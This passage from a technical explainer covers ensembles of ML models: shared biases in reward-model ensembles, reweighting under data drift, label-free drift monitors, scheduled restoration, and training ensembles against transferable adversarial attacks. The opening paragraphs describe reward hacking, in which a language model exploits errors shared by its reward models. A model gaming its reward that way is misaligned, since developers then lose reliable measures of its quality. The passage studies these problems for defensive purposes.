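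Averaging can even make matters worse. Suppose a concise response is truly worth 5 points and a padded one 4, but every reward model adds 2 points to the padded one for its length. Each model also makes an independent random error in comparing the two, with a standard deviation of 2. One reward model prefers the padded response 69% of the time, the average of four prefers it 84% of the time, and the average of 25 prefers it 99% of the time. This happens because averaging reduces the random errors that sometimes led a single model to prefer the better response.

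Reward hacking therefore resembles an attack more than ordinary drift, because training against the average score rewards the language model for finding errors that all the reward models share. Adding more reward models of the same kind will not correct these errors. The developer needs people to judge the language model's new outputs, or a reward model that doesn't share the same bias.

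## Reweighting and replacing members as the data drift

For some tasks, the right answer becomes known soon after the prediction. A grid operator that forecasts the noon demand for electricity knows the actual figure by one o'clock. An ensemble can use such answers to measure each member's accuracy while it runs, and give less weight to members that have become less accurate.

### Halving the weight of a member that errs

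The classic method comes from Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, and applies to yes-or-no tasks. Every member starts with a weight of 1. For each input, the ensemble adds up the weights behind each answer and outputs the answer with the larger total. When the right answer arrives, the ensemble multiplies the weight of every member that was wrong by a fixed factor, here one half. (The main version does this only when the ensemble's own output was wrong, but the same bound holds for updating after every input, as in this example.)

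| Input | Wrong members | Weights before (A, B, C) | Ensemble's output | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 1, 1, 1 | Right, 2 to 1 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| 2 | B and C | 1, 1, 0.5 | Wrong, 1.5 to 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 3 | B and C | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Right, 1 to 0.75 | 1, 0.25, 0.125 |
| 4 | A | 1, 0.25, 0.125 | Wrong, 1 to 0.375 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

Member A has more than half of the total weight on inputs 3 and 4, so it decides both alone, which a plain majority vote would never allow. It correctly overrules B and C on input 3 and wrongly overrules them on input 4. The fixed weights discussed earlier can also let one member decide alone, but these weights keep changing, and if A errs once more, B and C together can outvote it.

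The method comes with a guarantee, and its proof is short. Whenever the ensemble errs, the wrong members hold at least half of the total weight. Halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M errors by the ensemble, N members have a total weight of at most N(3/4)^M. If the best member has made m errors, its weight is (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. Solving for M gives

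M ≤ (m + log₂N)/log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log₂N).

If the best of five members makes 20 errors, the ensemble makes at most 2.41 × (20 + 2.32), or about 54. This bound holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that an opponent has chosen, because the proof doesn't depend on where the data come from.

For the same reason, the guarantee is only relative to the best member. If all five members are wrong on 500 of 1,000 inputs, the formula allows about 1,211 errors, more than there are inputs. Having several good members barely tightens the guarantee. If one of eight members makes 20 errors and the rest make more, the limit is about 55 errors. If four of the eight make no more than 20 errors each, Littlestone and Warmuth's result for groups of good members lowers the limit only to about 51. The method protects a builder who doesn't know which member to trust, but the bound doesn't guarantee any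 additional gain from members correcting each other's errors.

The factor of 2.41 is also a weak guarantee, since it allows more than twice the best member's errors. Littlestone and Warmuth describe a randomised version that picks one member for each input, with probability proportional to the member's weight. By changing the weights slowly enough, the builder can bring this version's expected long-run error rate as close as they like to the best member's.

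### When the best member changes

Reweighting can be slow to respond to drift, and the ensemble takes longer to recover if the old conditions lasted longer. Suppose member A makes no errors for a while and member B makes 20, so that B's weight falls to about a millionth of A's. Then the data change, and B is always right and A always wrong. The ensemble follows A through 20 more errors before the two weights are equal. If B had made 1,000 errors before the change, it would take 1,000 more errors by the ensemble to level the weights.

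One remedy is a minimum weight, as in Littlestone and Warmuth's variant, which stops halving a member's weight once it has fallen to a set fraction of the average. With five members and a fraction of one tenth, their formula allows at most about 21 + 3.1m errors in each stretch of data, where m is now the number of errors made by the best member in that stretch. This limit holds even if no one specifies when the stretches begin or end, and it no longer depends on the length of the previous stretch. However, the factor on the best member's errors rises from 2.4 to 3.1.

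Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, restore the weights more directly. After each update, every member gives up a small share of its weight, which the others divide equally. With a share of 1% in the example above, B's weight never falls below about 2% of the total, however often it is wrong. After the change, the ensemble makes six errors and then follows B. In another version, members give up weight according to their own losses, so a member that keeps being right keeps its weight. For a run with k changes of best member, the extra loss compared with the best possible sequence of members is then at most proportional to

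k log N + k log(L/k),

where L is the loss of that best sequence. The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula.

Weights that adapt faster also rely on a shorter record of each member's performance. In the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, quickly raising the weight of the one forecaster that succeeded in the Delta wave could have made the combined forecasts worse a few weeks later. Some researchers have therefore preferred equal weights under drift. Minku, White and Yao, in *The Impact of Diversity on On-line Ensemble Learning* (2010), mention one group that chose equal weights because the next data may not resemble the most recent, and another that found no consistent gain in accuracy from weighting.

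### Dropping members and adding new ones

Reweighting members helps only if at least one of them suits the new conditions. After a concept shift there may be no such member, in which case the ensemble needs a new one.

Dynamic Weighted Majority (Kolter and Maloof, 2007) is a weighted-vote ensemble that trains its members continually, reweights and removes them according to their own performance, and adds new ones according to the performance of the whole ensemble. By default, the software library scikit-multiflow checks every 50 inputs whether to reweight, remove or add members. It halves the weight of any member that is wrong at a check and removes any member whose weight falls below 0.01. If the best member keeps a weight of 1, another has to be wrong at seven checks before it is removed, which takes at least 350 inputs. When the weighted vote itself is wrong at a check, the library adds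 an untrained member, which then learns only from newer data.

Kolter and Maloof tested the method on thirty data sets and concluded that it outperformed single models that update continually, methods that store and reuse old examples, and ensembles with a fixed set of equally weighted members. Their earlier paper (2003) had found that, on two standard artificial tests, the ensemble learned a changing relation almost as well as its underlying learning method could learn each stage separately. That result is near-ideal, but artificial tests supply every correct label immediately.

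An adaptive random forest is an ensemble of decision trees, each with its own drift detector. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of simple questions about it. *OpenWoud* (2026), which describes a hardware design for running these forests, explains that the trees differ because each uses a random subset of the input variables and gives random weights to the training examples. Each tree adds a question only when it has enough data to choose one with confidence. When a tree's detector signals a change, the forest replaces that tree with one trained only on the new data. The output is a majority vote, so the trees that still work can outvote one that doesn't while its replacement learns.

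The need for drift detectors is less clear. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) compared methods on several data streams in which models that never updated did poorly. Adaptive forests beat single adaptive models, which supports using an ensemble. But a forest that kept learning without any drift detector was competitive with the adaptive random forest. Ordinary random forests retrained on stored data were also competitive on most of the data sets. The paper concludes that drift detection is "broken", but the result doesn't show that much, because a detector can still be worthwhile where retraining is expensive or somebody has to approve each new model. Still, the burden of proof is on the more complicated system, so a builder who can retrain regularly should try that first and use it as the baseline.

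How much the members should differ depends on how recently the data changed. Minku and colleagues tested this on artificial changes of varying speed and severity, where severity means, for instance, the share of possible inputs whose right answer changes. Before a change, less diverse ensembles made fewer errors. Shortly afterwards, highly diverse ensembles did better, whatever the type of change. This advantage mattered more for severe changes and faded over time. Diversity reduced the initial rise in errors but did not by itself speed up learning of the new relation between inputs and answers. A plausible explanation is that the members of a very diverse ensemble fit the old relation less closely, which makes them less accurate until that relation changes.

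No single level of diversity is therefore best throughout. In *DDD*, Minku and Yao address this by keeping several ensembles with different levels of diversity ready at the same time. They report better accuracy than other methods for handling drift, though their approach requires running more models.

### When labels arrive late or never

All of these methods need correct answers, which many systems get late. A hospital that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days may have to wait two weeks to score the prediction, so the weights reflect how the members performed two weeks earlier. In other systems an expert has to supply each label, and labelling everything costs too much. A self-driving car that misses a sign usually gets no correction at all.

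The obvious substitute is to raise an alarm when the distribution of the inputs changes, but *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that such alarms lead to unnecessary retraining. The paper points out that if one input variable is pure noise, a change in its distribution is detectable but shouldn't affect the model's accuracy.

Disagreement between members is a more selective signal, because a change that no member responds to doesn't set it off. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor of this kind called D3M. It uses a single network whose last layer has a distribution of possible weights instead of fixed ones, so it can generate many slightly different models cheaply. The monitor sets its threshold as follows:

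1. It draws a batch of, say, 50 inputs from held-out data that resemble the training data.
2. It draws many sampled models and counts how often each one disagrees with the network's average prediction on that batch.
3. It records the highest of these disagreement rates.
4. It repeats this for many batches, which shows how high the figure gets when nothing is wrong.
5. It sets the threshold at a high quantile. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, that is the value which 90% of the healthy batches stay below.

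In use, the monitor calculates the same figure for each batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if that figure reaches the threshold. The 10% false-alarm rate applies to each check, so a system that checks once a day will raise about 36 false alarms a year even if the data don't drift.

Nguyen and colleagues tested detection on shifts known to harm accuracy: heart patients and tissue slides from other hospitals, and newly collected photographs. For three of the detectors, the table gives the share of trials in which each raised an alarm. The nominal false-alarm rate was 10%. Detectron, an older method, trains models to disagree on the new inputs while agreeing on the training data.

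| Detector | Heart patients, 10 / 50 inputs | Photographs, 10 / 50 inputs | Tissue slides, 10 / 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 13% / 64% | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |

With ten inputs, the deep ensemble detected shifts in heart-patient and tissue-slide data at a rate barely above its false-alarm rate. With 50 inputs, it caught most of the shifts but still missed about a third of those in heart-patient and tissue-slide data. Detectron did better, but it needs the original training data and further training for each check. D3M needs neither, but its results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart patients, compared with 4 for Detectron.

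A good monitor should also avoid raising alarms when a change is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and tested it on later half-year periods. Its accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients from other age groups, accuracy fell clearly, and every method they compared detected it.

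D3M's sampled models mostly agree because they share everything except the last layer. To increase disagreement, Nguyen and colleagues sample each model's answer from its predicted probabilities instead of taking the most likely class. Part of the measured disagreement is therefore the network's own uncertainty. This fits Abe and colleagues' finding that disagreement adds little warning beyond the members' individual uncertainty. The randomness also needs careful tuning, since too much produces perfect detection and constant false alarms. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate measured at the same setting.

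### Members that drift together

A monitor based on disagreement cannot detect a change that leaves the members wrong in the same way. In a pure concept shift, the correct labels change but the distribution of inputs does not, so the members give the same outputs as before and the monitor raises alarms only at its false-alarm rate. The same is true of any monitor that uses only the members' inputs and outputs. This is why Nguyen and colleagues' guarantees rest on assumptions about the kind of shift.

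The problem is worse when only some of the members drift together. Suppose three members detect obstacles, answering yes or no. A and B use the same camera, whose lens has slowly become scratched, and C uses radar. A and B now give the same wrong answer on 30% of inputs, while C is always right. The system has no labels, so it scores each member by how often that member disagrees with the majority.

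| Member | Actually wrong | Disagrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 |

The monitor correctly raises an alarm, but the scores single out C, the only healthy member. If the operator replaces C with a new model trained to match the majority's outputs, disagreement drops to zero and the alarm stops. The system is still wrong on 30% of inputs, and no remaining member could correct it.

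A few labels are enough to avoid this. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one side of any disagreement is right, so the first labelled disagreement counts against A and B. With weighted majority, their combined weight falls from 2 to 1 after that input, which ties with C, and to 0.5 after the next, so C outvotes them from the third disagreement on. An operator who can get only a few labels should therefore use some on disputed inputs before removing any member, and the rest on a random sample of inputs where the members agree, because errors that all three share never cause a disagreement.

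### Restoring members on a schedule

Another approach is to reload each member regularly from a clean stored copy, whether or not it shows signs of trouble, so the system doesn't have to identify which member is at fault. Engineers call this rejuvenation and have long used it for software that degrades as it runs.

Mendonça, Machida and Völp (2023), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Perception Systems using N-version Programming and Rejuvenation*, modelled it for self-driving cars. Each member is healthy, compromised (still answering, but less accurately) or out of action. The model calculates how much time the system spends in each combination of states, and averages the system's reliability over them. The results depend on these assumptions:

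- The voter and the timer for restoration never fail.
- An attacker compromises one member at a time, after 1,523 seconds on average, or about 25 minutes.
- A healthy member is wrong on 8% of inputs and a compromised one on 50%. Healthy members' errors overlap, but those of compromised members are independent.
- A compromised member stops working after another 3,000 seconds on average, and the system then notices and repairs it.
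- Every 600 seconds the system restores one member, chosen at random because it can't tell which are compromised.
- Withholding an answer is safe, so reliability counts wrong outputs but not inconclusive votes.

The error rate for healthy members comes from tests on traffic signs, and the time to compromise comes from earlier work on self-driving cars. Most of the other figures are estimates. With these inputs, six members with restoration reached a reliability of 0.935, compared with 0.823 for four members without it. The two systems also differ in voting threshold as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restoration. The four-member system did better when compromise took less than 525 seconds on average or more than 6,000, or when compromised members were wrong less than about 30% of the time.

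In a later paper, *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) compare systems of the same size. They trained three networks on German traffic signs, then damaged each by changing a weight in one layer, which raised the average error rate from 6.3% to 24.0%. They put these figures into a similar model, with a restoration every 300 seconds.

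| Members | Without scheduled restoration | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Without scheduled restoration, a single member spends about half its time healthy and half compromised, so its reliability is 84.8%, the average of 93.7% when healthy and 76.0% when compromised. Restoring it every five minutes cuts the compromised time to roughly 9%. One restored member is then more reliable than three unrestored ones, so in this model restoration improved reliability more than redundancy did. Two members do better than three only because two may decline to answer when they disagree, and the model counts that as a success, which would be wrong for a car that has to act on every frame.

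Wen and colleagues also tried the method in a driving simulator, with three object detectors and random damage to their weights. The car collided in 33 of 40 runs without scheduled restoration, and in none with a restoration every 3 seconds. On the one route where they varied the interval, restoring every 9 seconds led to collisions in three of five runs. Detectors became compromised after 8 seconds on average, which made the test harsh. But the system also chose a compromised detector for restoration two times out of three, which made the test easier, since a real system would need some way to identify the compromised detectors.

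Restoring a member from a clean copy repairs damage to its stored weights or running program. It doesn't correct for drift, because the clean copy was trained on the same old data, and an adversarial example that fooled the member before restoration will still fool it afterwards. Machida (2025) treats restoration as the remedy for compromised models and retraining as the remedy for changed data. He compares constant retraining with retraining only after a failure, and finds that which one keeps a system available longer depends on the conditions.

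It also makes sense to retrain members one at a time, as they are restored in these models. If a batch of new labels is corrupt, it damages only one member while the others still work, and their disagreement with the retrained member gives the operator a reason to inspect the batch before using it on the rest.

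## Training members so that one attack does not fool them all

Adding more ordinary networks to an ensemble gives very little protection against an attack that transfers from other networks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, altered photographs to fool one set of separately trained networks, then tested them on networks the attack had not used. A single ordinary network classified 16.1% of the altered photographs correctly, an ensemble of three 16.4%, and an ensemble of nine 17.0%. These differences are within the margin of error. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to improve on this by training the members together so that each has different weaknesses.

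### Why an attack on one network fools another

Some patterns in a photograph that help predict its label, such as the shape of an animal's ears, survive small changes to the pixels. These are called robust features. Non-robust features are faint patterns that mean nothing to a person but still correlate with the label, so a network gains accuracy by using them. A tiny change to the image can erase or fake them. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on earlier experiments in which networks trained independently on the same data learned similar non-robust features. On this account, an attacker who fools one network by faking the "cat" pattern in a picture of a truck will often fool the others too.

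The geometry is easiest to see in a linear model with two classes, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total determines the class, and the margin is the distance of the total from zero on the correct side. The most damaging change of a given length η points directly against the model's weights. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, show that this change lowers the margin of a second model, with weights w, by

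η‖w‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two models' weights. If the weights point the same way, the second model suffers as much as the first, assuming weights of equal length. At 60 degrees it suffers half as much, and at 90 degrees not at all. In a neural network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights, but its direction changes from one input to the next.

As two models become more accurate, their boundaries between classes become more alike, and attacks transfer between them more easily. Making attacks transfer less is therefore likely to reduce accuracy on unattacked inputs to some extent.

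### The transfer table

To measure how well attacks transfer between members of an ensemble, a tester starts with inputs that every member classifies correctly, attacks one member at a time, and runs the altered inputs through all the members. Here is an invented result for three members.

| Attack made on | Fools A | Fools B | Fools C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 85% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 100% | 15% |
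| C | 25% | 20% | 100% |

The diagonal entries give the success rate of a white-box attack on each member, and the other entries give the transfer rate, which is how often an attack on one member also fools another. Transfer averages 41%, but an attack on A also fools B 85% of the time. When both are fooled, the right answer has no majority, so the worst pair matters more than the average here.

Papers define transfer differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues take the attacks that fooled the first member and measure the share that also fooled the second. *TRS* (2021) uses the share of all inputs on which both members were right before the attack and wrong after it. If an attack fools the first member on half of the inputs and also fools the second member on 60% of that half, transfer is 60% by the first definition and 30% by the second.

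The choice of test attack can matter even more. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial examples against one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and tested them on other networks. A basic method that repeats small gradient steps fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a transformer, 7.5% of the time. A stronger method, GRA, with the same perturbation limit, fooled VGG-16 84.6% of the time and ViT 46.3% of the time. Mixing architectures reduces transfer, but a tester who used only the basic method would greatly overestimate the protection.

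### DVERGE: learning from the other members' weaknesses

Two methods from 2019 add a term to the training loss to make members differ. ADP (adaptive diversity promoting) rewards members for distributing their probabilities differently over the wrong classes. GAL (gradient alignment loss) penalises members whose loss gradients point in similar directions.

DVERGE works on the fragile features directly. For two members, i and j, it proceeds as follows:

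1. Pick two training images at random, for example x, a cat, and xₛ, a truck with the label yₛ.
2. Alter the truck image slightly until member j responds to it internally as it does to the cat. If hⱼ(z) is the output of one of member j's layers for an image z, the altered image x′ⱼ is the z that minimises ‖hⱼ(z) − hⱼ(x)‖² while differing from xₛ by at most ε at every pixel.
3. Train member i to classify x′ⱼ as a truck.

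The altered image still looks like a truck, but member j tends to classify it as a cat, so the alteration contains the fragile features that member j associates with cats. Each member trains on the images made against all the others. The loss for member i is

Σ ℓᵢ(x′ⱼ, yₛ), summed over all j ≠ i,

where ℓᵢ is large when member i gives the stated label a low probability. Training averages this loss over random pairs of images and changes the layer at random. No separate term for ordinary images is necessary, because the altered images are so close to them.

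Yang and colleagues measure diversity by how strongly member i rejects the label "cat" for x′ⱼ. This quantity has no upper limit, so training to maximise it directly might never settle. They instead train member i to give the image its correct label, "truck", which is a stable target.

In ordinary adversarial training, a network trains on attacks against itself, so it has to stop relying on its fragile features. A DVERGE member trains on attacks against the other members, so it can keep fragile features of its own as long as the others don't share them. These features help it classify ordinary images but also make it easy to attack directly.

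Yang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with small networks whose probabilities they averaged. In ensembles of three, between 3% and 6% of successful attacks on one DVERGE member also fooled another. For ADP, 60% to 70% did, and two of the three GAL members were both fooled by more than 80% of the attacks. The next table gives accuracy for ensembles of five. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.03 allows a change of about 8 brightness levels out of 255. The transfer attacks came from separate, ordinary ensembles, and an image counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 altered versions of it correctly.

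| Training method | Clean | Transfer, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.02 | White-box, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.2% | 0% | 11.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 91.1% | 33.3% | 32.2% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 55.0% | 47.7% | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Adversarial training | 78.6% | 73.8% | 69.6% | 59.5% | 48.5% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 83.4% | 76.6% | 73.2% | 59.2% | 42.2% |

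DVERGE lost only 2 points of clean accuracy and still classified more than half of the images correctly under transfer attacks that fooled the ordinary ensemble every time. Under a white-box attack on the whole ensemble, its accuracy fell to 19.0% at a perturbation limit of 0.02 and to 5.2% at 0.03. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy at 0.03 to 42.2% but cut clean accuracy to 83.4%. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination was 4.8 points more accurate on clean images and 6.3 points less accurate under the white-box attack at the largest limit.

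The 55.0% accuracy also depends on the attacker developing the attack on ordinary networks. When the attacker instead trained a separate set of DVERGE ensembles and developed the attack on those, accuracy at the same limit was 26.7%. This attacker knew the training method but not the weights of the target ensemble's members.

Increasing the number of DVERGE members from three to eight raised accuracy from 51.0% to 65.0% under the ordinary transfer attack, and from 10.2% to 26.3% under the white-box attack at 0.02. With adversarial training alone, the same increase added less than 2 points in either test. However, the same attacks can still fool two DVERGE members. In one five-member ensemble, trained with larger alterations, 79% of the attacks on the second member fooled the fourth.

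### TRS: different gradients and smoother networks

GAL uses gradients that point in different directions as a sign that members have different weaknesses, but *TRS* shows why this is insufficient. A gradient describes a network only near one input, and an attack that takes 50 small steps moves away from that input. If the gradients change direction quickly along the way, two networks with perpendicular gradients at the start may share a weakness a few steps later.

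The paper's upper bound on transfer makes the same point mathematically. It applies to attacks that aim for a particular wrong class. The share of inputs on which such an attack fools both networks is at most

(r₁ + r₂) / (c − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²),

as long as the denominator is positive. The symbols have these meanings:

- r₁ and r₂ are the networks' average losses on ordinary inputs.
- c is the smallest loss that either network gives the attacker's chosen class on any unaltered input.
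- ε is the length of the permitted change.
- B is the greatest length of a loss gradient.
- β is the fastest rate at which a gradient can change. A low β means a smooth network.
- S is the greatest cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients, which is 1 if they ever point the same way.

Making identical gradients perpendicular lowers S from 1 to 0 but reduces the factor in brackets only from 2 to 1.71. Halving B halves that whole term, and a lower β reduces the last term. Shorter and steadier gradients can therefore matter more in this bound than gradients that point in different directions.

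TRS therefore penalises both properties. For each pair of members with gradients g₁ and g₂, it adds to the ordinary training loss

λ₁|cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ₂ max(‖g₁(z)‖ + ‖g₂(z)‖),

where the maximum is over all images z within a small distance of the training image, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. The first term uses an absolute value because the plain cosine is lowest when the gradients are exactly opposite, and training would then produce members that contradict each other. The second term looks for the steepest nearby point because a network can be flat at the training image and steep right beside it.

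Experiments that used only parts of the loss support this design. An ensemble trained with only the first term classified 56.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a one-step attack with a perturbation limit of 0.02, but none under a 50-step attack with a limit of 0.01. Under the same 50-step attack, a version that penalised steepness only at the training image classified 15.7% correctly, and full TRS classified 50.5% correctly.

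The following results are for ensembles of three on CIFAR-10, as reported in *TRS*. The white-box columns use the 50-step attack.

| Method | Clean | Transfer, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 91.6% | 0% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.1% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 49.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 65.8% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

TRS did best under attack but had the lowest clean accuracy, 7.4 points below the 94.1% of an ordinary ensemble. That gap is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as negligible. Each pass through the training data also took 3.7 times as long as with DVERGE. The paper reports that the smoothness term contributed more to robustness than the term for different gradients, so some of the improvement probably comes from making each member harder to attack, which does not require an ensemble.

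### Smoother members can share more attacks

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues limited each network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, by capping how much each layer could amplify a change. A tighter cap made each network harder to attack, but the attacks that did succeed against one network were more likely to fool the others.

They offer a partial explanation. If both networks' losses have a Lipschitz constant of L, an attack of length ε made on the first network satisfies

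gap in loss on attacked inputs ≤ 2Lε + gap in loss on ordinary inputs.

As L falls, the two networks have to respond more similarly to the attack. Both might withstand it, so this doesn't prove that the attack transfers. The evidence for transfer comes from the experiments with groups of three networks.

The finding seems to contradict *TRS*, in which smoothness reduces transfer, but the papers define transfer differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose an attack fools the first network on 80% of inputs, and 30% of those successes carry over to the second. Both networks then fail on 24% of inputs. After smoothing, the attack fools the first network on only 40% of inputs, but half of those successes carry over, so both fail on 20%. Transfer has fallen from 24% to 20% by the definition in *TRS* and risen from 30% to 50% by the definition in *LOTOS*. The ensemble is safer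 in this example, but joint failures fall by only a sixth, while successful attacks on the first network fall by half.

Their remedy, also called LOTOS, makes corresponding layers of different members sensitive to different changes. A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix, and some input direction comes out more amplified than any other. An attacker gains most by pushing in that direction. Let A and B be the matrices of corresponding layers in two members, and let a and b be the directions of length 1 that each amplifies most. LOTOS adds the penalty

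max(0, ‖Ab‖ − m) + max(0, ‖Ba‖ − m),

which is zero when neither layer amplifies the other's most sensitive direction by more than a chosen amount m. For convolutional layers, they prove that suppressing this one direction also limits the response to the next most important ones. Applying the penalty only to the first layer worked about as well, which makes the method cheap. It also allows members with different architectures, since their first layers all receive the same image.

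Their main tests on CIFAR-10 used ensembles of three and transfer attacks from separately trained ordinary and smoothed networks.

| Method | Clean | Under transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 30.3% |
| Smoothed | 94.7% | 35.2% |
| Smoothed, with LOTOS | 94.6% | 36.3% |
| TRS | 94.4% | 30.8% |
| TRS, smoothed, with LOTOS | 92.7% | 41.5% |

LOTOS improved on the ordinary ensemble by 6 points, but smoothing accounted for 4.9 of them. TRS barely helped here, though it ran with default settings rather than ones tuned for these networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, adding LOTOS to TRS raised accuracy under attack from 12.3% to 20.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 73.3% to 67.2%.

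LOTOS helps more in larger ensembles. In the test of ensemble size described at the start, increasing the number of members from three to nine raised the accuracy of smoothed networks from 26.4% to 27.5% without LOTOS, and from 32.2% to 45.1% with it. The extra members helped little unless training had made them different. The attacker in these tests did not practise on networks trained with LOTOS, and DVERGE's result against an attacker who copied its training method suggests that accuracy would be lower against one who did.

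### Training against attacks on the whole ensemble

The more recent *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also uses adversarial training, but to train the members collaboratively. Its method, CEAT, generates attacks against the ensemble's averaged output and trains every member on them, giving extra weight to images on which the other members disagree.

Consider three members, a, b and c. If b and c both classify an attacked image correctly, member a can do little harm, and if both are wrong, it can do little good. When one is right and the other wrong, a usually decides the result. While training a, CEAT therefore compares p_b and p_c, the probabilities that b and c give to the true class. It multiplies a penalty on the change that the attack causes in a's output by

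e^(μ|p_b − p_c|),

where μ sets how quickly the weight grows with disagreement. A similar term for unaltered images, with a strength of λ, protects clean accuracy.

The table shows white-box results on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031. All the methods included adversarial training, which is why the older ones do far better here than in the earlier tables. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks. FASTEN, another ensemble method, reuses information from earlier stages of training.

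| Method | Clean | 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| FASTEN | 81.2% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| CEAT, favouring clean accuracy | 89.1% | 52.1% | 46.7% |
| CEAT, favouring robustness | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

The robust version of CEAT had about the same clean accuracy as DVERGE and was 7.5 points better under AutoAttack, so it did more than trade clean accuracy for robustness. However, its accuracy was 7.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under the 20-step attack. On CIFAR-100, the same version had 59.9% clean accuracy and 27.7% under AutoAttack. The table has no results for an adversarially trained network on its own, so it can't show how much of the robustness comes from having several members.

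### An attacker who knows one member, or all of them

If an attacker obtains the weights of only one member, these methods can make them much less useful. The strongest result is for DVERGE, where only 3% to 6% of attacks transferred between members. The ensemble method in *CEAR* (2026), which combines smoother members with training that makes them differ, was less effective. On CIFAR-10, attacks on one network at a time, with a limit of 0.03, still defeated the ensemble 46% of the time, compared with 60% and 97% for two alternatives.

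A builder can also keep different models in reserve and switch when someone attacks the one in use. Hsu and colleagues tested this idea on small decision trees of nearly equal accuracy. When they attacked the most accurate tree, the trees whose predictions on ordinary data differed most from its own generally resisted the attack best. But publishing a varied set of models can expose more private data. An attack that reconstructs training data was more accurate when it used a varied set of trees than when it used a set of similar ones.

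Low transfer protects much less against an attacker who knows every member. Take three linear models whose weights have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and an input on which each has a margin of m. By the formula of Hsu and colleagues, an attack on one model does not change the outputs of the other two, so transfer is zero. But an attacker who knows all three can combine two of the attack directions into a change of length √2 × m, about 1.41m, that brings two models to their decision boundaries. A slightly longer change in the same direction defeats the majority vote. Even with perfect diversity, the attacker needs a change only about 41% larger than the one needed to fool a single model.

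The DVERGE results show the same weakness in neural networks. At a limit of 0.03, at most 6% of the attacks on one member of a three-member ensemble fooled another, but a white-box attack on all three together cut the ensemble's accuracy to 2.2%. A transfer table covers only attacks that ignore the other members, so good results in one are little evidence that the ensemble can withstand an attacker who takes every member into account. These figures also come from the methods' own developers, and the next section covers independent tests.

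Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, trained ten networks and started with an ensemble of five. They used a verifier, a program that either finds an input with a stated property or proves that none exists. For each pair of networks, it looked for one small change to an image that would make both wrong, using 200 images that all ten networks classified correctly. They then repeatedly swapped a member that shared many such errors for an unused network that shared fewer.

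If no permitted change fools any two members at once, at most one member can be wrong, and a majority vote of three or more members is safe on that image. Transfer tests cannot establish this, even when few attacks transfer. But the computation the verifier needs can grow exponentially with network size, and Amir and colleagues applied it only to ensembles that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing.

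## Testing the ensemble against an attacker who targets all of it

An attacker who has every member's weights can attack the combined output directly. If the ensemble averages its members' outputs, it computes

F(x) = (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_N(x))/N,

and the gradient of F is the average of the members' gradients. To the attacker, F is one more differentiable function, and projected gradient descent works on it as it does on a single network. A majority vote has no useful gradient, because its output stays constant and then jumps. But the attacker can run the attack on the average and check after each step whether the vote has changed.

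The linear models from the previous section show how much extra members can help. Suppose N members have weights of length 1 and the same margin m, and the cosine of the angle between any two members' weights is c. The averaged model then has weights of length √((1 + (N − 1)c)/N), so the smallest change that fools it has length

m√(N/(1 + (N − 1)c)).

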